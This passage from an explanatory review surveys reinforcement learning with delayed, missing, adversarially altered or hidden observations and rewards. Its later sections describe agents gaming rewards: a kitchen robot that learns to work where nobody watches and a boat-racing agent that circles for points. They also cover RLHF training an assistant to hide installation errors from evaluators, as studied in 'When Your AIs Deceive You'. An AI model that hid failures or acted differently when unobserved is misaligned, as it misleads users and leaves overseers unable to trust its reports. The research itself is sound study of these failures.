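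Missing observations are harder because the agent never gets them, even after the episode. Chen and colleagues assume that each observation arrives independently with probability at least $\lambda$ and that the agent knows when one is missing. To learn what an action does, the agent must see the state both before and after it, which happens with probability $\lambda^2$. The regret is at most about $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$ times a factor that depends on $\lambda^2$. This factor is 1 if 90% of observations arrive, 4 if 50% do and 100 if 10% do.

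This bound grows faster with the number of states than the one for delay. A second algorithm removes that disadvantage. Its regret bound, after enough training, is about $H^4\sqrt{SAK}$, which grows faster with episode length. It also needs more than a fraction $1 - 1/A$ of the observations to arrive (75% with four actions). The researchers suspect that agents need a different strategy below that level, but have not proved it.

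### What even the best policy loses

A delay also causes a loss that no amount of practice can remove. Suppose that a switch has two positions and flips with a probability of 10% at each step. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly names the current position. If it sees the switch with a delay of $d$ steps, its best policy is to name the last position it saw, which is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + 0.8^d}{2}$$

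The agent earns an average reward of 1 per step without delay, 0.90 with a delay of one step, 0.66 with five and 0.55 with ten. An agent that never sees the switch earns 0.5. In a 100-step episode, a five-step delay reduces even the best policy's total reward by about 34. Over $K$ episodes, this loss grows in proportion to $K$, while regret grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, so the loss from the delay eventually becomes much larger than the regret.

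Uncertainty about what happened during the delay causes the loss. If the switch never flipped, or flipped at every step, the agent could work out the switch's position and the delay would cause no loss. Chen and colleagues prove that the same holds for any process without randomness. In general, the loss depends on how uncertain the agent is about the current state and on whether the best action differs between the likely states.

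A single extra step of delay can make an agent perform much worse. In one constructed example, the state stays the same until the only step that brings a reward, and the best action at that step depends on the state. With a delay of $d$, the observation arrives just in time and the agent loses nothing, but with a delay of $d + 1$ it has to guess and is wrong half the time.

Chen and colleagues also measured the loss in a simulated chain of 20 states with five actions. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step it spent in either of the two middle states, so it could earn at most 10 in a ten-step episode.

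| Delay | Loss, moves succeed 99% of the time | Loss, moves succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 2 steps | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 3 steps | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 4 steps | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The losses grow with the delay and with randomness, as the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence of how much delay harms performance. As the paper describes the test, one of the five actions moves the agent towards the middle from every state. A policy that always chose that action would be optimal and would need no observations, so the loss should be zero at every delay. Something else in the experiment must have caused the differences.

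### Merging augmented states that mean the same thing

Many augmented states differ only in ways that don't matter. If a robot moves along a line and every move succeeds, "left, then right" and "right, then left" both return it to where it started, unless it is at one end. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) merge augmented states that lead to the same belief. If the process has no randomness, each belief assigns all its probability to a single state, so at most $S$ merged states remain. The 10,240 augmented states in the earlier example shrink to at most 10. The researchers prove that the best policy for the merged problem is also the best for the delayed one, and that their bound on the amount of practice needed no longer depends on the delay.

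If the process is random, two augmented states rarely produce exactly the same belief, so the method can instead merge states whose beliefs are nearly the same. This loses some reward, but Lee and colleagues give an upper bound on the loss.

For robots with continuous positions and speeds, the method uses a shortcut that is exact only when there is no randomness. It trains two policies together. The first learns the delay-free version of the problem from stored data in which the software has matched each action with the true state at that moment. The second receives the augmented state and is trained partly to choose the same actions as the first. Only the second policy, which works from delayed input, has to control the robot.

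The method was tested on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a million training steps and five repetitions. One task was HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Without delay, the widely used learning algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) achieved an average return (total reward per episode) of 8,608 on this task.

| Method | Delay of 5 | Delay of 10 | Delay of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
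| SAC with past actions added | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| Best earlier method (BPQL) | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

Adding past actions to the agent's input preserves the best policy in theory, but with a delay of 20 the agent learned almost nothing in a million steps. At that delay, the new method scored highest of the delay-handling methods on all six tasks. At delays of 5 and 10, an earlier method that imitates a delay-free policy beat it on two tasks, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d. The scores are averaged over the whole of training, so differences between methods partly reflect how fast each one learns.

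The researchers then added random noise to the actions, which weakens the assumption behind the shortcut. With noise of up to 5% of the largest possible action, the new method kept at least 90% of its noise-free score on all five tasks. At 10%, it kept 65% of its score on HalfCheetah, while BPQL kept 75%. It lost a larger share of its score than BPQL on three of the five tasks. The method also requires a fixed delay.

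### Observations that arrive out of order

In a network, delays usually vary, so an observation can arrive after a newer one. If each observation shows the complete state, the agent can ignore the older one. If observations are partial, such as camera images that show only part of a room, the older one may still be useful. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Each observation is 0 or 1, and the agent must know whether the number of 1s so far is odd. If a single observation is missing, both answers are equally likely. When it arrives, the agent can work out the answer only if it has kept the other observations, because its earlier belief of 50–50 doesn't help.

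Their method therefore revises its beliefs about the past. It uses a world model, a neural network that learns how a hidden state changes and what observations it produces. To find the current belief about that state, the software works forward through recent time steps. The model corrects the belief at steps where the observation has arrived and only predicts at the others. A Kalman filter treats missing readings the same way. The software saves the belief from just before the first missing observation and recalculates from there when a late observation arrives. It never has to store more observations than there are time steps in the longest possible delay.

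All the late observations have arrived by the end of an episode, so training uses complete records in the right order. Karamzade and colleagues also store each observation's delay, so they can reconstruct which observations the agent had at each moment and train the policy on those. They report that the method consistently outperformed earlier ones designed for fully visible states. An agent trained with a wide range of delays did much better when delays were shorter than in training, and only slightly worse when they were longer. The software needs the time at which the sensor made each observation, so wrong timestamps like those on Ingenuity's images would cause errors.

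A common workaround in robotics is to wait for the late observation before acting. But a self-driving car that has just detected an obstacle with a fast sensor can't wait for the slower ones, and even braking may not be the safest response.

### Using the true state only during training

All these methods give the policy more information to process at every step. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, leave the policy's input unchanged and change only the training. They use an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how much total reward an action will bring. Only the actor is needed after training.

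With a fixed delay of $\tau$ steps, the state at time $t$ appears in the observation at time $t + \tau$. After an episode, the software can therefore match every action with the state in which the agent took it. The critic receives both this state and the delayed observation, but the actor receives only the delayed observation. An ordinary critic would link each reward to a state from $\tau$ steps earlier, which would make its estimates less accurate.

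López and Cruz tested eight simulated control tasks with delays of up to 16 steps and 20 training runs for each combination. Their score summarises performance across all delays, where 0 is equivalent to acting at random and 1 would match the best single episode at every delay.

| Task | SAC | SAC with past actions | Hindsight critic | Hindsight critic with past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
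| HalfCheetah | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Reacher | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Hopper | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Among six algorithms whose actor received only the delayed observation, the hindsight critic scored highest on four of the eight tasks. PPO, a standard algorithm that makes no allowance for delay, scored highest on three. The hindsight critic also struggled to learn good behaviour when the delay was 16 steps.

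Better training can't fully compensate for information missing from the actor's input. Like a server-room policy that uses only a minute-old reading, an actor that doesn't receive its past actions can't distinguish some states, however accurate its critic is. This is probably why the combination that included past actions usually did best. An actor without them also has to learn how far ahead to anticipate, which López and Cruz say is feasible only if the delay is fixed.

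### Deciding when to pay for a measurement

Sometimes observations are missing because they are expensive, so the agent has to decide when one is worth having. Suppose the agent with the switch can see its current position at any time, but incurs a penalty for each look. The longer it has gone without looking, the more it gains from doing so. With a penalty of 0.2 per look, the best schedule is to look at every second step, and with a penalty of 1, every sixth. With a penalty of 2.5 or more, the agent should never look.

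Measuring can also change the thing that the agent wants to measure. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, study a phone app that encourages people to be active. A survey tells the app how committed a user is, but too many surveys make the user lose interest. At each step, the agent first decides whether to measure the hidden state $u$ and then chooses its main action. Let $V_1$ be the expected future reward after measuring, $V_0$ the same without measuring, and $b$ the agent's belief. The advantage of measuring is

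$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim b}\left[V_1(u) - V_0(u)\right] + \left(\mathbb{E}_{u \sim b}\left[V_0(u)\right] - V_0(b)\right)$$

The term on the left is the effect of the measurement on the future, which is negative if surveys annoy the user. The term in parentheses is the value of knowing the state before acting. It is never negative, because the agent can always ignore that information.

Being able to measure the state also makes learning easier. In general, the amount of practice an agent needs under partial observations can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Gao and colleagues prove that it doesn't if the agent can always accept a penalty to see the true state, at least when there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on what the agent sees without measuring.

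They tested their agent on 42 simulated users, based on data from real participants in a programme called HeartSteps, and repeated each test 50 times. Every day, the agent decided whether to send a survey and whether to send a suggestion to go for a walk. They compared it with agents that always or never sent the survey:

- When surveys did no harm, the agent that always measured did best, and the one that chose when to measure was close behind.
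- When surveys did a little harm and the user's commitment affected whether a suggestion would work, choosing when to measure was clearly best.
- When surveys did more harm, never measuring was best. The agent that chose had to learn about the harm by causing it, although it earned reward faster later on.

(The paper's text and figure disagree about which of the two levels of harm was larger. This account follows the figure, which makes more sense.)

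In other problems, some actions reveal more than others. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) gives each action its own probability of revealing the next state. The augmented state is again the last observed state and the list of actions since, but the list can now grow to any length. Each observation shows the complete state and resets the list, so the agent can plan a sequence of actions to last until the next observation. Ryabchenko and Mou prove that regret grows with the amount of practice at the same rate as for an agent that sees every state. Regret is again measured against the best policy under the same limits on observation. The proof assumes that the agent can find the best of infinitely many sequences, but in the experiments it chose from 1,012.

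More observations help a trained agent only if they would change its actions. These experiments simulated two rivers, each with six positions. In one river, swimming upstream was always the best action. The agent learned this even when it saw its position only 5% of the time, and it learned faster than with frequent observations because it committed to longer sequences of actions and so explored more. In the other river, the reward was in the middle and the current pulled the agent away from it. Agents that saw their position more often earned more reward in this river because they could correct their course.

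### When the observation is false

A false observation is worse than a missing one because the agent may act on it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary $\nu$ changes what the agent observes. When the true state is $s$, the agent sees $\nu(s)$ and chooses its action from that, but the action takes effect in $s$. The adversary must choose $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$, usually of states close to $s$, because without this limit it could make the observations worthless.

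An adversary chooses whichever report does the most harm to the agent's current policy. In ordinary partial observability, by contrast, each state produces each observation with a fixed probability. If a sensor misreports the switch 10% of the time at random, the agent can calculate how likely a report is to be true.

The switch also shows why there may be no best policy. Suppose the adversary can report either position at any time. An agent that trusts the reports earns nothing, while one that guesses at random earns 0.5 per step. A random policy can therefore be better than one that always responds to a report in the same way, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process. An agent that always answers "up" does as well as possible when the switch is up but very badly when it is down, and the reverse is true for "down", so no policy is best for both positions. Zhang and colleagues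 prove both results with a different example.

They also prove a limit on the damage. The adversary can change the agent's actions only by making it see a different state, so the loss is small if the policy acts in nearly the same way in all the states in $B(s)$. The loss is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, d$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less each later reward counts, and $d$ is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that the adversary can cause. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the limit is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}\,d$. No policy can lose more than $200\,R_{\max}$ in total, so the limit is only informative if $d$ is less than about 0.01. It is more useful as a guide to training. At each training step, the software searches for the false state in $B(s)$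 that changes the agent's action the most, and adds a penalty for that change.

This training worked much better than letting the agent practise under attack. The table shows average rewards without an attack and under the strongest attack tested. The first three tasks use simulated walking robots, Reacher uses a robot arm, and the last two are Atari video games.

| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
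|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −27.9 | −5.4 | −12.1 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 |

In Pong, an attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 made the ordinary agent go from winning every point to losing every point.

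All of this protects only against false states within $B(s)$. The false angle of 50.6 degrees on Qantas flight 72 was far from the true 2.3 degrees. A set $B(s)$ wide enough to include it would make the policy act nearly the same whether or not the aircraft was about to stall.

### What robustness costs when observations are correct

In these tests, the penalty did little harm to performance when there was no attack. The score in BankHeist fell by 5%, and Reacher's result got somewhat worse. Humanoid's score rose by 26%, perhaps because the penalty makes it easier to learn a task with 376 input values. Training under attack did much more harm. On Hopper, an agent trained with attacks on half its steps scored only 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training, and an agent trained with attacks on every step scored 6. Training had become unstable, and these agents were no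 better at resisting attacks.

Training with this penalty takes little compute, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents trained this way later proved vulnerable to stronger attacks, which plan many steps ahead. The paper explains the weakness with an agent that has to cross a valley by one of two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer but wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog a small error could make the agent fall off. A penalty on sudden changes of action makes the agent steer more smoothly, but doesn't teach it to choose the wide bridge.

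To learn to act well on false observations, an agent has to take their long-term effects into account. One way is to train the adversary that chooses the false observations as a second learning agent, alternating with the first. This has produced more robust policies, but it takes about twice as much practice. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra practice by using the fact that whatever the agent loses, the adversary gains. The agent's own estimates of future reward can therefore be used to find the most harmful false observation, without training a second agent. Their method can also reuse stored experience, which the earlier approach could not.

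An agent that has learned to expect the worst takes the longer route over the wide bridge even in clear weather, when it doesn't need to. It could avoid these needless detours if it knew when to distrust its observations. Fog is easy to recognise, but an adversary would try to make false observations look like those from a clear day.

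## What does an agent learn when its reward or feedback is hidden?

The agents in the previous section received late or false observations, but their reward was correct during training, so training still moved them towards the right goal. A faulty reward can change the goal an agent learns. For example, a server-room agent might be meant to hold the room at 24°C. It observes the room through an accurate thermometer, but its reward depends on a second one that reads two degrees low. The agent learns to hold the room at 26°C, where its reward is highest. Replacing the faulty thermometer doesn't change this behaviour until someone retrains the agent. A controller with a programmed target of 24°C returns to that target as soon as its own sensor works again.

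### A supervisor who leaves the room

Often an agent receives no reward signal because the person or device that reports the reward is absent. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this by adding a second process, the monitor, to the usual environment. The monitor has its own states and actions, and it determines what the agent receives in place of the true reward $r$. Unlike a safety monitor, it cannot block actions. Most work on the model assumes a truthful monitor, which passes on either $r$ or the symbol $\bot$, meaning that no reward is visible. The agent can also incur a penalty for using the monitor. Its task is to maximise the sum of all rewards and penalties, including the rewards it never sees.

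As an invented example, a kitchen robot earns 1 for washing a plate carefully and −2 for washing it carelessly, because careless washing breaks plates. A supervisor reports these rewards when present, and the robot can call the supervisor in for a penalty of 0.2 per plate. When the supervisor leaves the room, the reports stop but the task stays the same. Many programs would record the missing reward as zero, with these results:

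| Action | True value | Value if unseen reward counts as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, watched | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Careful, unwatched | 1 | 0 |
| Careless, watched | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Careless, unwatched | −2 | 0 |

A robot that learns from the recorded values keeps calling the supervisor for every plate, even after it knows how to wash and would do better alone. If the supervisor can't come, careful and careless washing look equally good to the robot. A robot that still breaks most of its plates learns to work where nobody is watching, because a recorded zero is better than −2.2.

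Parisi and colleagues instead use a reward model, which estimates the reward for each state and action from the times it was visible and supplies that estimate when the reward is hidden. They prove that this leads to the best policy if the monitor is truthful and the agent keeps getting chances to see every reward.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) compares ways of handling unseen rewards, using a simulated robot that waters eight plants. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 for each step at which it saw its reward. An agent with a reward model soon stopped asking to see its reward and performed best. Two other agents kept asking. The paper reports that the one that counted unseen rewards as zero asked at every step, while the one that discarded those steps asked only when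 watering. The paper may have swapped these two labels, because an agent that counts unseen rewards as zero gains nothing by asking while it moves between plants.

### Why optimism about untried actions fails

While it is still learning, an agent has to decide when observing its reward is worth the penalty. Many algorithms explore through optimism, giving every untried action a high estimated value that falls if the agent tries the action and the reward is lower than estimated. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this fails in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button incurs a penalty.

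1. Both coins start with the same high estimate, so the agent takes the nearer one.
2. No reward is visible, so nothing lowers the estimate.
3. In the next episode the agent has the same estimates and takes the small coin again.

This continues indefinitely. The agent already expects the maximum from each coin, so pushing the button looks like a pure loss. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can learn this only by pushing it during training.

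Their algorithm, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, uses counts instead of optimism to decide when to explore. At each step it finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often, say $N$ times, and computes $\log t / N$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far. If the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent heads for that combination by the quickest route it knows. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, the agent makes sure it has tried every combination, including those that involve the button, at least about 9 times by step 10,000 and about 14 times by step 1,000,000. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, exploration takes up less and less of the agent's time. The researchers prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy, again provided that every reward is visible in some circumstances.

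### Rewards that the agent can never see

That condition often fails in practice. If the kitchen supervisor never works evenings, the robot gets no evidence about tasks that arise only in the evening. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call such a problem unsolvable if no single policy is best for all the reward functions that fit what the agent can see, and hopeless if every policy is best for at least one of them, for instance when no reward is ever visible.

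Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, settle for a policy that does as well as possible if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see the outcome of the third. Under this rule, the agent should take the gold, even though it may miss the treasure.

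The difficulty is that an agent that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen will never go and look. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore divide training into two kinds of episode. In ordinary episodes, the agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen and remains mildly optimistic about the rest. In observation episodes, it aims only to reveal unseen rewards. After $n$ failed attempts to see a particular reward, the algorithm takes the chance of success on the next attempt to be at most

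$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of caution. With $\beta = 3$, this is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear. In the experiments, the number of observation episodes grew only as the logarithm of the total.

The paper gives the first bound on how long an agent in a monitored problem takes to learn, measured as the number of steps on which its policy is noticeably worse than the target. The bound grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If that probability is 5%, the bound is 20 times as large as if it were 100%. A separate proof for a simpler problem shows that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

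Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, a snake worth −10, and some cells with a hidden reward of −10. The algorithm learned to reach the treasure while avoiding the hidden penalties, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept visiting the penalty cells because nothing corrected its random initial estimates for them. Low initial estimates would have fixed that in the long run. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and equally well on the other 5. On the grid, an agent told in advance how the monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps. All these problems are small enough to count visits to every state.

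### Guessing unseen rewards from similar situations

The plant-watering problem has more than $10^{18}$ states, so a neural network has to estimate rewards for states it has never visited. These estimates can let an agent do well even when the problem is formally unsolvable. When rewards were visible only in the left half of the room, Mohammedalamen and Bowling's agent still watered the plants on the right almost as well. The rewards it saw were consistent with the plants on the right needing no water, but the network tends to treat similar-looking things alike, which in this case was correct.

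They then placed cacti, which are harmed by watering, only in the unwatched half. The agent watered them about as often as ordinary plants, even though the cacti looked different.

To make the agent more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models with different random starting points. These models agree where there is plenty of data and tend to disagree elsewhere. During training, the software repeatedly drew ten of them and improved the policy using the one that gave the lowest value. In this test, the watched half contained both plants and cacti, and the unwatched half also had unfamiliar kinds of plant. An agent with a single reward model watered one unfamiliar kind 4.0 times per episode on average, though this figure varied widely between runs, compared with 3.3 for ordinary plants in the watched half. The cautious agent watered that unfamiliar kind about 80% less and ordinary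 plants slightly more. But it had no evidence that the unfamiliar plants should stay dry. This kind of caution helps if doing nothing is harmless, but a new plant that needed water would have died.

### Rewards that arrive late

The kitchen supervisor might also come back in the evening and find the broken plates. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, analyse an agent that sees every state immediately but receives the rewards for episode $k$ only $d_k$ episodes later. The rewards may change from episode to episode, in a way that an adversary fixes in advance. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and a total delay $D = \sum_k d_k$, they prove that regret is at most about

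$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt{D}$$

Regret here is the shortfall from the best single policy in hindsight. Roughly, the square root comes from balancing two sources of regret. An agent that changes its policy by a small amount $\eta$ per episode takes time proportional to $1/\eta$ to learn, and adds regret in the same proportion. By the time a late reward arrives, the policy has changed by $\eta$ times the delay, so all the late rewards add regret proportional to $\eta D$. The sum of $1/\eta$ and $\eta D$ is smallest when $\eta = 1/\sqrt{D}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{D}$.

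If every reward is 25 episodes late, $D$ is $25K$ and the delay adds about $5H^3\sqrt{K}$. Per episode, this addition shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. Late observations of the state are more harmful, because an agent needs to know the current state to choose an action but uses the reward only to learn. In the previous section's example of a switch, a five-step delay permanently reduced the reward by about a third.

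No algorithm can make the extra regret grow more slowly than $H\sqrt{D}$, so the bound has the right dependence on delay. Its dependence on episode length may be loose by a factor of up to 100 for episodes of ten steps. The algorithm improves on earlier work by deliberately adding delay. It waits for later episodes to show how often a policy reaches each state, and keeps updating the policy in the meantime. This removed a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ that had separated the best upper and lower bounds for six years, even when feedback was not delayed.

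The analysis assumes that each late reward comes labelled with the state and action that earned it. A supervisor who finds broken plates in the evening usually can't identify the state and action responsible. In their original paper on monitored problems, Parisi and colleagues point out that treating the supervisor's later complaint as an ordinary delayed reward either breaks the Markov assumption or requires the state to include a long record of earlier events.

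### Rewards that are false

So far, every reward that reached the agent was true. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop that assumption. In their corrupt-reward Markov decision process, the agent in state $s$ sees

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

where $R$ is the true reward, between 0 and 1, and $C_s$ is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. Another comes from a real experiment with a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its score was high, although it lost every race. Like a sensor's constant offset, these errors are the same on every visit, so more practice only makes the agent more certain of them.

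Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose a robot sees a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. These could be the true rewards, but the robot would see the same numbers if each true reward were 1 minus the observed one, making the shower worth 0 and baking 0.4.

| Policy | Regret if the rewards are true | Regret in the mirror-image world |
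|---|---|---|
| Always shower | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always bake | 0.4 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The robot receives the same data in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it earns r in one, it earns 1 − r in the other. It therefore cannot guarantee a regret below 0.2 per step, which is half the worst policy's regret. By the general theorem, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

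The theorem allows extreme corruption, but regret can be high even when most rewards are true. Even if at most two states are corrupt and good states are plentiful and easy to reach, in some cases the average regret approaches $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that knows about corruption and tries to infer the true reward can do just as badly as one that trusts whatever it sees, because it still has to settle on some state and can't tell from the data whether that state is corrupt. These are worst cases, not typical behaviour. Choosing at random among many states that look good, instead of always taking the best-looking one, reduces the risk. If 2 of 100 such states are corrupt, the agent ends up in one of them only 2% of the time.

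A more reliable solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other places. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns the shower's reward only by standing in it, where the sensor fails. If a person in another room can also rate the shower, the agent can compare that rating with the sensor's. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if, for every state, it gets evidence either from a place known to be uncorrupted or from more than $2q$ places, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, so that a majority vote gives the right answer. Shoukry and Tabuada's rule for sensors has the same form, since three thermometers are needed to correct for one bad one. But the vote works only if corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the evidence. It can fail if people misjudge the shower itself, because their ratings will be wrong in every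 room.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Such shared misjudgments are a practical concern for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, software fits a reward function to their choices, and the model trains to maximise that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where these evaluators see only a log of the model's work. An evaluator judges each log by the average value of the events that could have produced it, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. With enough comparisons, RLHF selects whichever policy looks best on this measure.

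Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the value it appears to have. Some courses of events look better than they are and others look worse. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: $E^+$ is higher and so is $J_{\text{obs}}$. The policy looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
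- *Overjustification*: $E^-$ is lower and so is $J$. The policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. If each course of events always produces the same log, and RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, at least one of these failures must occur. The selected policy has a lower $J$ but a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the optimal policy, so by the equation it must have a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$.

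In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then decides whether to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. Drivers alone are worth 1, and both together are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the assistant hides the error messages, because the user would rather know. When only the drivers appear in the log, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure. The two cases in the table differ in how often the CUDA installation succeeds and how strongly the evaluator suspects a hidden failure on seeing such a log.

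| After installing the drivers | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the 50% case, showing errors is the best policy, but the evaluator rates hiding them highest. The evaluator values a log without errors at −2, the average of 1 for a success and −5 for a hidden failure, and values an open failure at −4. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. This changes only if the evaluator assigns a probability above five sixths to a log without errors hiding a failure.

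Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help, though. In the 10% case, the installation is so unlikely to work that the assistant should stop. But stopping produces the log that the evaluator distrusts, so RLHF selects a visible attempt that will probably fail. This is called overjustification, and here the assistant loses 3.5 in real value to show that it isn't hiding anything. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour.

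Lang and colleagues checked these predictions with a simulated evaluator. For evidence from people and language models, they cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led to deceptive behaviour when evaluators saw only part of the work or had limited time.

### When feedback still reveals the true goal

The training software could instead account for what the evaluator didn't see. Suppose it is given the exact probability that the evaluator assigns to each course of events after seeing each log. These probabilities form a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, which turns the true value of every course of events into the apparent value of every log. If $\mathbf{B}$ turns a change in the true values into zero, the evaluator's choices stay the same, so no amount of feedback can detect the change. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback determines the true values,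 up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, exactly when no change to the rewards of individual states can produce such an undetectable change in the true values.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change the feedback. The software could then assign a very high value to hiding errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

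In another example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. NumPy normally installs without any message, so the log of a successful install looks the same as the log of stopping after Python. In this case, the feedback does reveal the goal. The value of Python by itself can be inferred from feedback on other logs, including those of visible failures, and this determines the value of stopping after Python. The value of a silent NumPy install can then be worked out from the average that the evaluator assigns to the ambiguous log.

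Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen a worse policy. It found the best policy in three of them, but they attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback there was still ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Finding out what an evaluator believes is harder, since beliefs vary from person to person and nobody has a belief about every possible state of a computer. One alternative they suggest is to have people check some of the work in full, which takes more effort, and combine those judgments with easier ones based on the logs.

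## What happens when a language-model agent's information goes out of date?

A language-model agent can receive every observation it asks for and still act on wrong information, because everything in its context describes the past. A file or record can change after the agent reads it, and other conditions can change while the model is still deciding what to do.

### A file changes after the agent has read it

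A tool result normally stays in the model's context until the run ends. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition of when such a result is stale. Suppose the agent reads a source $R$ at step $i$ and receives the observation $o_i$. At a later step $j$, with context $C^j$,

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \ \text{ and }\ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

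An observation is stale, whatever its age, if it is still in the agent's context but differs from what the agent would get by reading the source again. A price read an hour ago is not stale if the price hasn't changed, but one read a second ago may be.

In one example, an agent maintains the code of an online shop. It reads in a configuration file that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent wrongly says that it doesn't qualify. For an order of 120, the same outdated information would have led to the right answer, so the error can go unnoticed for a long time.

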